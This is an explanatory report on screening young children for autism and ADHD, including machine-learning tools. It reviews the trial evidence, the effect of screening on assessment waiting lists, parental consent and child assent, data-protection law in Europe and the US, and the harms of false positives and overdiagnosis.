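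In the largest study, only 50% of children diagnosed before 14 months kept the diagnosis, compared with more than 84% of those diagnosed after 24 months. Babies diagnosed after being flagged by a screening tool would therefore need a later assessment to confirm the diagnosis. All five studies ended when the children were about four or five, and the Exeter group wants researchers to follow them into primary school.

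### Trials in children found by screening

The group found only four studies of early support in children identified through screening. Three were randomised trials and the Swedish one was not.

| Study | Children | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 16 | Coaching for parents at home | Better language and social skills during the coaching, little difference at 32 months |
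| Sweden, 2016 | 71 | Two intensive learning programmes or usual care | No clear difference between the groups after two years |
| United States, 2017 | 87 | The same coaching as in 2015 | No evidence of better communication, everyday skills or autism symptoms |
| Australia, 2021 | 89 of 104 randomised | Coaching for parents with video of them and their baby | Milder autism symptoms and fewer autism classifications at age three |

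The Australian trial is the most encouraging. The odds of meeting the criteria for autism at age three were 82% lower in the coached group (odds ratio 0.18), though the data are compatible with a reduction as small as 32%. The evidence on symptoms is weaker. Its p-value of 0.04 came from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08. The Exeter group had to ask the researchers how they had recruited the babies, and learned that a minority at one site had come through referral.

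The economic model in *Estimated Therapy Costs and Downstream Cost Consequences* estimates that this coaching would save Australia's disability insurer A$10,695 per enrolled child by age 13, after therapy costs. The model bases the coaching's effect on this one trial, which followed the children only to age three, so the saving depends on that effect lasting.

The 2017 American trial found little direct benefit for children, although *A Developmental Social Neuroscience Perspective on Infant Autism Interventions* notes that coached parents became more responsive to their babies. Changes in the parents' behaviour were linked to better communication in the children. This link is a reason to study coaching further, but parents who change the most may differ from other parents in ways that also help their children.

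None of the three randomised trials tested the effect of a screening programme for toddlers. They enrolled babies of about one year who had early signs of autism but were too young for a certain diagnosis, and only about 40% of the American children later met the criteria for autism. The Swedish children screened positive at two and a half and were then diagnosed, as they would be in a programme, but their support was not randomly assigned.

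Trials of this kind are small because few children qualify. The 2017 researchers needed 102 children to detect the effect they were looking for. They received 8,709 completed questionnaires and randomised 87 children, about one per 100 questionnaires. At that rate, a trial of 500 children would need about 50,000 questionnaires.

Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children*, extended the Exeter group's search to August 2022 and found no further studies of support for children identified by screening. They note that their review did not cover some possible benefits, such as fairer access to diagnosis and parents' relief at having an explanation.

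Newer research on very early support has not filled the gap. Dowds, MacWilliam and colleagues (2025), in *A pilot evaluation of the Baby Social ABCs caregiver-mediated intervention*, adapted a coaching programme for toddlers to babies of 6 to 15 months, but a pilot mainly tests whether families can and will take part. *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* describes a meta-analysis of support for children under two with early signs or a diagnosis, which found gains only in everyday skills as reported by parents, who usually know whether their child received the support. Evidence for play-based support is better in preschool children, whose language and social communication improved.

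### The case for screening now

*Effect of a Computer-Based Decision Support Intervention on Autism Spectrum Disorder Screening*, a 2019 paper, gives the usual argument for screening, which is that behavioural therapy works better the earlier it begins, yet many children are diagnosed years later than they could have been. Usual care does not seem to be closing this gap in Britain, since the paper on the English study reports no evidence that the age at diagnosis had fallen over the previous decade.

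The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence summary on screening for autism spectrum disorder in pre-school children* (2022) includes comments from adults who described years of harm before a late diagnosis. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health favoured screening at 18 to 24 months, but accepted that the evidence did not yet meet the committee's criteria.

Earlier detection through screening helps children only if screening leads to earlier diagnosis and earlier diagnosis improves their lives. As evidence that screening leads to earlier diagnosis, Kurmashev and Karaieva cite the Utah cohort, in which children who screened positive were diagnosed at 38.5 months on average, compared with 48.5 months for those who did not. This comparison cannot show that screening caused the difference. Toddlers with marked signs are more likely to screen positive and more likely to worry a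 parent or doctor, so many would have been diagnosed earlier without screening. Even if screening caused the full ten-month difference, M-CHAT flagged only a third of Utah's autistic toddlers, so the average gain across all of them would be about three months. Researchers could measure the gain by comparing clinics that screen with similar clinics that do not.

The second claim has some support from randomised trials. In one, toddlers aged 18 to 30 months who received the Early Start Denver Model, an intensive play-based therapy, gained more in IQ and everyday skills than toddlers in usual community care. In another, children who started a parent-delivered programme at 18 months made larger gains in language and social communication than those who started it at 27 months. The second trial is the most relevant evidence on timing because it assigned starting ages at random. But the Utah children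 were diagnosed at three or four, and a benefit from starting at 18 months instead of 27 may not apply to starting at 38 months instead of 48.

The US task force also doubted that results from referred children apply to children found by screening, whose signs are often milder. *Advances in supporting development in autistic children and youth* reports that one meta-analysis found larger effects in children who began with stronger language, thinking and everyday skills, so children found by screening might benefit more than referred children. However, Brian, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Does baseline language ability predict response to early intervention for toddlers*, note that attempts to predict which children respond have given inconsistent results. It is reasonable to assume that the trials apply to children found by screening, but only a trial in those children can test this.

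### From a flag to an assessment

Even effective support helps only the children who reach it, and many flagged toddlers do not get the referral they need first. In one American study described by Kurmashev and Karaieva, clinicians referred 31% of children who screened positive to a specialist for evaluation. In another, 11% were referred for a full autism evaluation immediately after a positive screen. Among 10,000 toddlers, SenseToKnow would flag 176 who are autistic. If clinicians referred 31% of them, about 55 would go on to a specialist. The real number might be higher, since clinicians probably refer children with clearer signs more often.

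Some referred families never attend an assessment. In most of the studies that Grigore and colleagues reviewed, between 57.5% and 100% of children who screened positive completed one, but in one study only 9.2% did. Those who do attend often wait a long time for a diagnosis. The average gap between a first developmental screen and an autism diagnosis was 26.9 months in a large American network. In *Referral patterns and outcomes of children*, a Malaysian study of children who had failed the M-CHAT, it was about 13 months. An observational study in the UK's National Health Service found an average of 375 days to diagnosis.

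In a randomised trial, a family navigator, who guides parents through appointments, raised the share of children who received an autism evaluation from 4% to 11%. The share who got a plan for early support was about the same, at 23% with a navigator and 22% without. Only 45% of the families who should have had a navigator got one, so a better-run service might achieve more.

### What a screen would add to the waiting list

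The NHS study also found that diagnosing a child took an average of 11.5 hours of professional time. The table uses that figure to estimate the work that different tools would create among 10,000 toddlers, 200 of them autistic, if every flagged child had a full assessment.

| Tool | Assessments | Professional hours |
|---|---|---|
| M-CHAT-R/F, at the accuracy in its main validation | 268 | 3,100 |
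| Israeli milestone model at 24 months | 580 | 6,700 |
| SenseToKnow with M-CHAT-R/F | 958 | 11,000 |
| SenseToKnow | 2,058 | 23,700 |

These totals are probably too high, because clinicians could rule out autism quickly in some children. But the totals also leave out the time needed to run the screen and explain the results.

A hypothetical service that assesses 400 children a year, each after a 375-day wait, has about 410 children waiting at any time. SenseToKnow with M-CHAT-R/F would wrongly flag 774 toddlers in a year. If they all joined the queue and the service hired no one, the queue would reach about 1,185 after one year, and a child joining it would wait about three years. The screening programme would therefore lengthen the wait for autistic children whose parents had already sought help.

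Few British services have room for more referrals. In a national survey cited by Kurmashev and Karaieva, referrals rose by 115% between 2015 and 2019, while three-quarters of services reported flat or falling funding. Only 17.9% of services always met NICE's timelines. Some clinics have shortened waits, and one American model linked to early support cut them to about six weeks, but these results come from particular groups of children. A service that could afford more assessors might help more children by first using them to clear its existing queue.

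### What clinicians want from an alert

A health-record model's results would probably reach doctors as an alert in the child's record. Emovon and colleagues observed 18- to 24-month visits at three Duke clinics and interviewed eight clinicians and 20 caregivers about what such an alert should contain.

The clinicians wanted to see which entries in the record had raised the child's score and what they should do next. They liked the idea of a summary score with colours linked to specific actions, and asked for scripts to help them explain the system to parents. They wanted to see the information when they opened the child's chart before the visit, and to be interrupted only when they could act on it. They also asked for a way to track whether an evaluation had been booked and completed. Tracking could be the most useful feature, because so many children are lost to follow-up after a positive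 screen.

Caregivers wanted the clinician to tell them the result in person during the visit. They also wanted to know what part AI had played and which data it had used, and to leave with a list of local services.

Emovon and colleagues suggest interrupting clinicians only for high-confidence predictions and showing the rest in the chart. Doctors would then dismiss fewer alerts, but they could overlook most autistic children, because few of those in the Israeli study had the highest scores. The interviews were about example alerts, in a health system that already screens toddlers electronically, so they show what clinicians would like but not whether such alerts would change what happens to a child.

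### Support without a diagnosis

The UK criteria require planners to consider alternatives to screening. One is to help children according to their difficulties, whether or not they have a diagnosis. A two-year-old who isn't talking could start speech therapy while clinicians work out why.

NHS England's *Operational guidance to deliver improved outcomes in all-age autism assessment pathways* says that waiting for an autism assessment should not stop a child from getting other help. *A New Path Ahead* (2026), a report by the UK autism charity Autistica, says that the law does not require a diagnosis for support, but underfunded services often do. It recommends a standard assessment of each person's strengths and support needs, starting with people on waiting lists.

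This approach fits the evidence on early autism, because some early diagnoses change and many children wrongly flagged for autism have another delay that needs attention. Britain could start with the general development checks that health visitors or other staff already carry out when children are about two. The UK committee pointed to these checks when it answered calls for screening in 2022.

Basing support on need has weaknesses too. Autistica warns that, without more money, services could use needs assessments to restrict access to diagnosis. It wants governments to expand clinical assessment first, and to hold back a national rollout until outcomes have improved. Support based on need also depends on someone noticing a child's needs. A good screening tool might help most with children no one has raised concerns about, although the Israeli model was least accurate for them.

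The support offered also has to work. NHS England says there is limited evidence for sending parents on parenting-skills courses while they wait for an autism assessment, and that services rarely consider whether the courses harm families. It finds better evidence for programmes that help parents communicate with young children. A fair test of screening would compare it with spending the same money on assessors and programmes like these.

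### A child flagged for ADHD at three or five

Autism can be diagnosed in a two-year-old, but a three-year-old with a high ADHD score usually cannot get a diagnosis. If the child's behaviour is already causing trouble, a service could offer NICE's first steps, watchful waiting and group support for parents, but those parents would seldom need a model to know that something was wrong.

If nobody is worried about the child, any help offered has to take little time or money and be very unlikely to do harm. At 5% prevalence, about six in seven children flagged by a model as accurate as the Alberta one would not receive an ADHD diagnosis within four years. A long course for the parents of flagged children would mostly take time from families who did not need it.

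More help is available at age five because the child is at school. A teacher could give shorter instructions, break work into smaller steps and check progress each term, even without a diagnosis. But most of the Alberta model's accuracy comes from teachers' answers, so its flag would often repeat what the teacher had just reported. A model based on medical records, such as Duke's, could give a school new information if the family agreed to share it.

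The Alberta and Duke teams tested how well their models predicted a diagnosis, not whether acting on the prediction helped the children. A school system could test this by randomly assigning flagged five-year-olds to extra classroom support or ordinary teaching, then comparing their schoolwork, behaviour and friendships at nine. Until there is such evidence, the most defensible response when a model flags a five-year-old is to reassess the child after a term or two, with reports from both the parents and the teacher.

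## Consent, assent and the use of children's data

Machine learning screening raises four separate questions: whether to test the child, whether developers may use the child's data to build a model, whether anyone may store or share the result, and whether the family wants to hear about it. Clinics often ask for one signature at most. A model that reads school or medical records could flag a child before the parents know the model exists, yet a school can reassess a flagged five-year-old after a term only if the parents know about the flag.

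Parents can reasonably agree to some uses of their child's data and refuse others. For example, a mother might want her son tested today but object to a company keeping the video, and a father might let a university study old records but not want a phone call about his baby's 30-day score.

England's screening programmes already separate some of these choices. NHS England's *National population screening programmes*, updated in June 2026, explains that people can decline a test, stop the invitations, withhold their data from research and stay off national disease registers. Other uses are not optional. NHS England uses all participants' data to check that services are safe, and it keeps the records of people who opt out, although it stops inviting them. This is sound because a programme that deleted unflagged children's data could never find out how many cases it had missed.

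Parents can refuse a tablet test such as SenseToKnow, because it needs a toddler to sit on someone's lap for ten minutes. A health-record model needs nothing from the family, so parents who haven't been told about it cannot refuse it. Engelhard and colleagues call this approach "passive monitoring". NHS England also reads records without asking first, but mainly to find out whom to invite to screening, whereas a health-record model screens the child by reading the record.

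The UK National Screening Committee's *Informed choice* sets the standard that people decide whether to accept or decline screening based on accurate information about the condition, the test, its risks and uncertainties, and what might follow. It adds that programmes should present accepting and declining as equally valid. A model that scored every child in the background, without offering this choice, would fail the standard even if it were perfectly accurate.

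### Whether a research waiver covers live use

Duke researchers developed their autism models without consent from the children's families. Engelhard and colleagues report that the university's ethics board waived consent because the procedures posed minimal risk and asking everyone in a large set of old records was not feasible. US research rules allow such a waiver when a study poses minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, and would not harm participants' rights or welfare.

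The waiver was reasonable for that study because the team worked inside a protected computing environment and no doctor or parent saw a score. Those reasons do not apply to live use. A score in a child's chart can lead to a referral, months of worry and an entry that other professionals read, so the risk is no longer minimal. Asking for consent is also practicable. The Duke study required at least one visit before 30 days of age, partly because a live system could use a similar criterion. A clinic using such a criterion would have met every family before scoring the baby.

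A health system could reply that using the tool in practice is ordinary care, so research rules don't apply. Doctors already check children's records for warning signs without asking permission, and the US health privacy law, HIPAA, lets them use records for treatment. This argument is strong when a doctor is already worried about a child's development. It is weaker when software scores thousands of children about whom nobody has raised a concern, because that is screening, which families are usually expected to have a choice about.

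A prospective test that hides current patients' scores from their doctors falls between research and care. An ethics board might waive consent for the scoring, but the researchers would know which babies had high scores while the parents did not. Inviting flagged children and a random sample of the others to the same assessment would ease this problem. Parents could agree to the assessment or refuse it, and an invitation would not reveal the child's score.

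### Opt-in, opt-out and notice

An opt-in programme scores a child only after a parent agrees. This gives families the most control and suits any test that records a child, but it reaches fewer children. More than a quarter of the families invited to the Duke study of SenseToKnow declined. If the same share refused a national programme, and their children were as likely as others to be autistic, the app would flag about 50 fewer autistic children per 10,000 toddlers. The loss could be smaller, because people may accept a routine test more readily than a research study. It could also fall mostly on families with little time or little trust in the health service, whose children may already be the most likely to go undiagnosed.

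An opt-out programme scores every child unless a parent objects. It reaches more children and saves staff time, but a parent who doesn't respond may have agreed, missed the letter or been unable to read it. European data protection law does not count silence as consent, so a health service using this design would need another legal basis, such as its public duty to provide care.

A service that relies on notice alone publishes what it does with children's data and offers no individual choice. This is hard to defend when the result concerns a named child, but easier when the data is used for planning and nobody receives a score. In a London study of ADHD in school pupils, the local mental health service sent identifying details of its patients to the Department for Education, which matched 82.5% of them to school records. The resulting dataset also covered local pupils with no referral, who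 made up about 93% of the 56,258 pupils analysed. Ter-Minassian and colleagues say that the project consulted clinical, patient and caregiver groups, and they point readers to a public summary. These steps seem proportionate for estimating how much ADHD support a district needs, but they would not be enough if a school later used the same data to single out pupils.

For an individual score, asking families to opt in at a routine visit is the best default, because they are already there and the question takes a minute. An opt-out design might become reasonable if a trial showed that screening helps children, since there would then be a clearer benefit to weigh against not asking families first.

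Consent also has to be voluntary in practice. Han and colleagues warn that parents may feel pressured to agree to a digital tool when refusing could mean their child loses a service. The risk is greatest where a clinic uses a model to order its waiting list. If a parent refuses the score, the child should keep the place set by the referral date, and the clinic should tell parents this when it asks for consent.

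### The child's own agreement

Assent is a child's own agreement, sought alongside a parent's legal consent. A toddler cannot understand a screening test but can object to one by crying, turning away or climbing down. Software may not recognize this behavior as an objection. SenseToKnow's model uses missing measures as information, so a toddler who refuses to cooperate may still receive a score, and the refusal may affect it. A clinic that takes the child's objection seriously would stop the session and record no result.

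ADHD tests involve older children, who can take part in the decision. A seven-year-old can understand that a computer game measures attention, that it is not schoolwork, that a teacher may see the result and that stopping is allowed. US research rules require assent from children whom the ethics board judges capable of giving it. Routine care has no equally firm requirement. Schools are a difficult place to ask for assent because children are used to doing what a teacher tells them.

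In *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority*, a 1985 English case about contraceptive advice, the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to treatment if he or she fully understands what it involves. Clinicians call this Gillick competence. It has no fixed minimum age and depends on the decision, so a 13-year-old might be competent to agree to a computer test of attention but not to a company's reuse of the recording. English law presumes that 16- and 17-year-olds can consent to treatment.

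A competent 14-year-old could therefore ask for an ADHD assessment without a parent's agreement. Keeping the assessment from a parent would be harder, because NICE expects reports from people who see the child in other settings, usually including a parent. English courts have given less weight to a young person's refusal than to their consent. In two cases in the early 1990s, the Court of Appeal allowed doctors to treat young people who refused. Both cases concerned serious illness, and a screening test offers no comparable reason to override a competent teenager's refusal.

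In the United States, parents generally give consent on a child's behalf until the child turns 18. Some states let minors who are judged mature enough consent for themselves, while others let minors consent to particular services. Washington, for example, lets people aged 13 and over obtain outpatient mental health treatment without a parent's consent. A company that offered teenagers an ADHD screen across the country would have to follow different rules in different states.

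### The child's later interest in not having a score

Parents consent on behalf of a child who will later be an adult with their own views. Doctors and philosophers have debated this problem for decades over genetic testing. A test can show whether a healthy child of a parent with Huntington's disease will develop the disease, which usually appears in middle age. Many adults at risk choose not to know, and a parent who has the child tested takes that choice away. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of a child's "right to an open future" became the standard argument for waiting until the child is old enough to decide. Professional guidelines generally advise against testing children for adult-onset conditions unless an early result would help them during childhood.

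Applied to screening, the argument is strongest against the 30-day autism score. Clinicians cannot assess autism for a year or more after that, the score leads to no established treatment, and most flagged babies are not autistic. But the score could stay in the record and influence how doctors, teachers or insurers see the child. Scoring a toddler is different, because autism is already affecting the child's development and the family would probably learn of it within a few years anyway.

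The main reply is that a missed diagnosis also limits a child's future. Adults who wrote to the UK committee described years of harm before a late diagnosis, and a pupil with unrecognised ADHD may come to believe that he is lazy. Someone at risk of Huntington's disease can still take the genetic test at 18, but an autistic person diagnosed as an adult has already missed years in which support might have helped. Both sides could accept the rule in the genetic guidelines that a test is justified if the result helps during childhood. They would then disagree about the evidence for early support, which is limited for children found by screening.

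A programme can partly protect the child's interests through how it stores results. The clinic could remove a score from the visible record once an assessment finds no condition, or let it expire at a set age. Staff checking the programme's accuracy would still need the score, and could keep it in a separate file that doctors and schools cannot open. The child should be able to see it later. European law gives people a right to have their data erased, but makes an exception for public health, so a screened child could not count on erasure at 18.

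### Data protection and emotion recognition in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health data, which includes information about a person's risk of disease or disability. A false positive is therefore health data even though the child does not have the condition. To handle health data, an organisation needs both a general legal basis and a specific ground, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care. The United Kingdom kept these rules after leaving the European Union.

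The GDPR gives biometric data special protection when an organisation uses them to identify someone. An app that films a toddler's face to track gaze, without identifying the child, would fall outside that category, but the recording would still count as health data if the purpose was to look for autism.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect a person. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this restriction in general but kept tight limits for decisions based on health data. Even if a clinician reviews every flag, nobody normally reviews the children whom the model leaves unflagged, and a decision not to refer a child can matter as much as a referral.

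The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) introduces the official interpretation, which is not binding because the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

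Whether the EU ban on emotion recognition covers a tool depends largely on what the tool infers. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* gives the Commission's example that concluding a person is happy counts as emotion recognition, while only detecting a smile does not. SenseToKnow measures gaze, blinking and head movement to predict autism, not an emotion, so it would probably be lawful in a nursery. A camera that rated pupils' interest in a lesson would be riskier, because the guidelines treat attitudes as emotions. Developers of ADHD tools would have to watch this boundary closely. Models that use only medical records or teachers' written answers are outside the ban, since neither is biometric data.

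The medical exception is narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the guidelines limit therapeutic uses to medical devices with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. General monitoring of well-being, such as stress detection, does not qualify. Data collected under the exception may not be used for any other purpose, so a school could not reuse a medical recording to manage behaviour. The Forum also notes an unresolved conflict between the AI Act's own definition of biometric data, which does not require that the data identify anyone, and a recital saying that the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR, which does require it. If a court followed the recital, many camera systems that do not identify children could fall outside the ban.

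### Apps, clinics and schools in the United States

In the US, protection depends more on who holds the data. HIPAA covers hospitals, doctors and insurers but not apps or wearable devices, as Techdirt's *RFK Jr. Wants Your Medical Records* (2026) explains. The same video of a child could have strong protection in a clinic's files and much less on a company's servers.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) fills part of this gap by requiring commercial online services to obtain verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply (Davis Polk, *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*). Personal information now includes face templates and voiceprints (BBB National Programs, *Reminder*). Companies must also get separate parental consent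 before disclosing a child's data to third parties. Mondaq's *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation.

According to the FTC's explanation of the amended rule, a company needs this separate consent, beyond consent to use the app, before it passes data to someone else to train AI. The rule applies to information that a service collects from a child, not to information that a parent supplies. It would cover a game that a child plays on the family tablet, but probably not the home videos that parents upload for Canvas Dx.

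The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment is one of three federal laws that matter in schools. In programmes funded by the Department of Education, it requires a parent's written consent before a school makes a pupil take a psychological test whose main purpose is to reveal psychological problems. A compulsory ADHD screen would probably need this consent. For voluntary surveys on such topics, schools usually have to notify parents and let them opt out. The law is a poor fit for a model that screens existing health or school records, because the pupil does nothing and may not be "submitting" to a test.

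The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act requires schools to get parental consent before first evaluating a child for special education, but it does not count a teacher's screening to choose teaching methods as an evaluation. A school could put an ADHD model in either category depending on how it described the model's purpose, so parents should ask what happens after a high score.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act generally requires written consent before a school discloses a pupil's records. One exception allows disclosure, under a written agreement, to organisations that develop, validate or administer predictive tests on the school's behalf. A developer could therefore obtain the records needed for a kindergarten ADHD model without asking any parent, although the exception limits what the developer may do with the data.

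### The dispute over the US autism data platform

A recent American dispute followed the government's announcement of a use of autism data before it had explained the safeguards. In April 2025 Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), described plans for a data platform that would include a new national autism registry. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *Disability Rights and Privacy Advocates Raise Concerns with Proposed Autism “Registry”* announced a letter of protest from the network, the American Civil Liberties Union and 80 other organisations. Within days, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) denied that it was creating a registry and said that it would link existing datasets.

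Families reacted quickly. Federal health officials said some autism clinics were deluged with requests to delete data and cancel appointments, according to CBS News' *Health agencies "not creating an autism registry," official says, contradicting NIH director*. The officials gave no numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown. NIH promised to analyse de-identified data and comply with privacy law, but HHS did not answer questions about whether people could opt out (The Irish Times' *Slippery slope to eugenics* (2025)).

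The platform was formally announced on 7 May 2025, according to *Smartwatches for Autism Research* (University of Michigan's Ford School). That September, Senator Lujan's *Letter to HHS on Autism Data Science Initiative* (2025) objected to a pilot that would link autistic people's public insurance claims to medical records and data from wearable devices. *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records* (Seitz and Tahir, 2026) reported that by June 2026 HHS was also seeking data from state systems that hospitals use to exchange identifiable records. Some public health leaders doubted that this was legal or useful. In August, *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) found that the project had missed its deadline and produced no evidence for the suspected link with vaccines, which decades of research had already rejected.

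The State of Illinois' *Executive Order 2025-02* (2025) bars state agencies from disclosing identifiable autism data outside the state government without written consent for a specific use, with exceptions that include disclosures required by federal law. It defines autism-related data as information revealing that someone "has been identified as autistic". A model's score might not fit that definition, since a high score does not identify a child as autistic. The order could therefore protect a diagnosed child better than a wrongly flagged one.

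The federal platform is for research, not screening, but it draws on the same kinds of records as a health-record model. Parents who fear how a government will use an autism code may avoid assessments or ask doctors to leave concerns out of the chart, which would make their children harder for a model to detect. A clinic that promises to protect a child's score should tell parents, before they agree, that it cannot rule out a future law requiring disclosure.

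### What to tell parents before a screen

The UK committee wants information for parents to cover the condition, the test, the possible results, the benefits and harms, any further tests, confidentiality and how to opt out. For a machine learning tool, parents should also be told what data the software analyses and whether the developer will learn from their child's data. The draft information below is for SenseToKnow and assumes it is offered to all toddlers in a population where 2% are autistic. It gives the earlier estimates as counts per 1,000 children, which many people find easier to understand than percentages.

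> We offer this ten-minute tablet test to every toddler, whether or not anyone is worried. It looks for signs of autism but cannot diagnose it. You can say no, and your child's care will stay the same. Out of 1,000 toddlers, about 20 are autistic. The test flags about 18 of them and misses 2. It also flags about 188 children who are not autistic, so most flagged children are not autistic, although some have another delay that we can help with. If the test does not flag your child, autism is unlikely, but we still want to hear about any worries, now or later. These numbers come from one study at four American clinics, and ours may differ. In that study the test wrongly flagged 13 of 28 Black children who had neither autism nor a delay, compared with 44 of 255 White children. If the test flags your child, we will offer a full assessment and tell you today how long the wait is. Nobody yet knows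 whether testing every toddler helps children in the long run. The tablet films your child's face, and software measures where your child looks and how your child moves. If your child is upset or wants to stop, we will stop and give no score. We protect the result, but the law could require us to share it. We need a separate answer to each of these questions. May we test your child? May the developer use the recording to improve the software? May we share the result with anyone outside this clinic? How would you like to hear from us?

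A leaflet for the 30-day health-record model would look much less attractive. Out of 1,000 babies, the model would flag about 9 of the 20 who are autistic and about 98 who are not, and clinicians could not tell the two groups apart until at least the following year. Many well-informed parents would probably decline. Out of 1,000 kindergarten children, an ADHD model as accurate as the Alberta one would flag about 36 of the 50 who have ADHD and about 216 who do not. Its leaflet should make clear whether the teacher will see the score.

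Before using any of these leaflets, a service should ask parents with different backgrounds and languages to read a draft and explain what a flag means. If many of them answer that the child is probably autistic, the service should rewrite the leaflet.

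## Weighing false positives, missed children and unneeded labels

According to the draft SenseToKnow leaflet for parents, the test flags about 18 autistic children and 188 others among 1,000 toddlers. Whether a health service should accept those numbers depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A screening programme can make four kinds of error, some much easier to notice than others.

| Error | What happens | When anyone would notice |
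|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The tool flags a child, and an assessment finds no autism or ADHD | At the assessment, perhaps after a long wait |
| Wrong diagnosis | Clinicians diagnose a condition the child does not have | Only if someone reassesses the child |
| Overdiagnosis | The diagnosis meets the criteria but brings the child no net benefit | Only by comparing groups of children |
| Missed child | The tool does not flag a child who has the condition | Years later, if at all |

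Accuracy studies use the clinician's diagnosis as the reference standard, so a flag counts as correct even when the diagnosis that follows is wrong or an overdiagnosis.

### False alarms

*Screening for autistic spectrum disorder in early childhood* found no studies that had assessed the harms of autism screening. *Psychological Impact of Autism Screening on Caregivers* (Aishworiya, Gangi and colleagues, 2026) later surveyed families from the Californian study that screened babies from six months of age. Of the 1,977 caregivers contacted, 1,272 replied. About a third (34.7%) remembered at least one negative feeling while completing the questionnaires, usually worry. More than half of those said the feeling passed within a day, and nobody called it intense. Most caregivers (86.2%) also remembered a positive feeling, such as curiosity.

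Negative feelings were more common among caregivers whose child had screened positive (41%) than among the rest (28%), and most common among those whose child turned out to be autistic (71%).

Aishworiya and colleagues conclude that these results support universal screening, which goes further than their data. The survey asked how parents felt while filling in the forms, not how they felt on learning that their child had screened positive. Parents answered when their children were about three, after they had learned how things turned out. The email reporting a positive screen said that many evaluations find no concerns, and the study then offered a free assessment by video call. Just over half of the children screened positive at least once, so a positive result was not unusual. The respondents were also better off and better educated than the families who did not reply.

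The survey is good evidence for the narrower claim that the questionnaires themselves seldom cause lasting distress. Only 32 of the 1,272 caregivers had negative feelings for a month or more, and 15 reported a moderate or large effect on their daily lives.

Interviews give more direct evidence of how families experience a false alarm. Aishworiya and colleagues describe a study of 26 parents whose children had false-positive autism screens. The parents were distressed while waiting for an answer but felt that benefits such as learning about autism and finding services outweighed the distress. In another study, parents and professionals described strain between parent and child, social withdrawal and the loss of a sense that the child was "typically developing". Neither study could measure how common these harms are.

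Researchers have measured distress more directly after false positives in newborn blood tests. In *Psychological Effects of False-Positive Results in Expanded Newborn Screening in China*, 17% of mothers with a false-positive result (only eight women) had stress scores in the clinical range, compared with none of the mothers whose babies had normal results. Babies with false-positive results were also hospitalized about three times as often in their first six months as babies with normal results, so some of the stress may have come from real illness.

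Other results are more reassuring. *Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Newborn Screening Results* describes a French study in which parents' stress had returned to the national level three months after a false positive for cystic fibrosis. English parents interviewed for *Parental Views on the Psychosocial Impact of False-Positive Results Following Newborn Screening* mostly felt immense relief, although some resented having gone through the ordeal for nothing.

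A further laboratory test usually settles a newborn screening result fairly quickly, but an autism assessment can take more than a year to arrange. Researchers have barely studied how that wait affects families whose children turn out not to be autistic.

False alarms also use up clinicians' time. NHS England raised this objection to existing questionnaires when the UK National Screening Committee consulted on autism screening in 2022. It said the extra work would make it harder to get an assessment for children whose parents, nursery staff or teachers had already noticed clear signs.

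### Wrong diagnoses

A full assessment clears most false alarms, but clinicians can make mistakes too. In the largest follow-up study, about one in six toddlers diagnosed as autistic no longer had the diagnosis a year or two later. Some of those children may have outgrown the diagnosis, and others may never have been autistic. The evidence review for the UK National Screening Committee lists the harms of an early diagnosis that does not last as a question that still needs research.

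Two responses to the 2022 consultation suggest why such errors happen. Traolach Brugha, a psychiatrist and epidemiologist, cited evidence that autistic traits fluctuate during childhood, which makes a single early assessment less dependable. The charity Autistica warned that children with lesser-known developmental conditions may be misdiagnosed with autism, and that sending every flagged child down the autism pathway could make this worse. According to the autism news site The Transmitter, the US task force also feared in 2016 that false positives would lead to misdiagnoses and unnecessary therapy.

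A machine learning score could add to the problem if it made clinicians more inclined to diagnose autism when a child's presentation is uncertain. A service could test this by hiding the score from a random half of its assessors and comparing how often each half diagnosed autism.

The best evidence of error in ADHD diagnosis comes from comparing children by birth month. Timothy Layton and colleagues studied the insurance records of about 408,000 American children (New England Journal of Medicine, 2018). In states where a child must turn five by 1 September to start kindergarten, children born in August are the youngest in their class and those born in September the oldest. Doctors in these states had diagnosed ADHD in 85 per 10,000 children born in August and 64 per 10,000 born in September. There was no clear difference in states with other entry dates.

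A one-month difference in age cannot change a child's underlying chance of having ADHD by a third, so adults must be judging some children against older classmates. If all the extra diagnoses were wrong, they would account for about a quarter of diagnoses among August-born children. But teachers may also overlook ADHD in the oldest children, who look mature beside their classmates. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

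A model trained on recorded diagnoses or teachers' ratings could learn this pattern and repeat it. Developers of kindergarten models such as the Alberta one should therefore report how often the models flag children born in each month. The developers already have the dates of birth, so this would take almost no extra work.

### Correct diagnoses that do not help

A doctor cannot identify overdiagnosis in an individual child, because the child meets the criteria and nobody knows how the child's life would have gone without the label. England's *Independent review into mental health conditions, ADHD and autism*, led by the psychologist Peter Fonagy, examined overdiagnosis nationally. Its final report, published on 9 October 2026, says it "cannot conclude that overdiagnosis is occurring at scale", according to Hits Radio's *ADHD and autism review finds risk of overdiagnosis*, but warns that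 the risk of overdiagnosis and misdiagnosis is growing.

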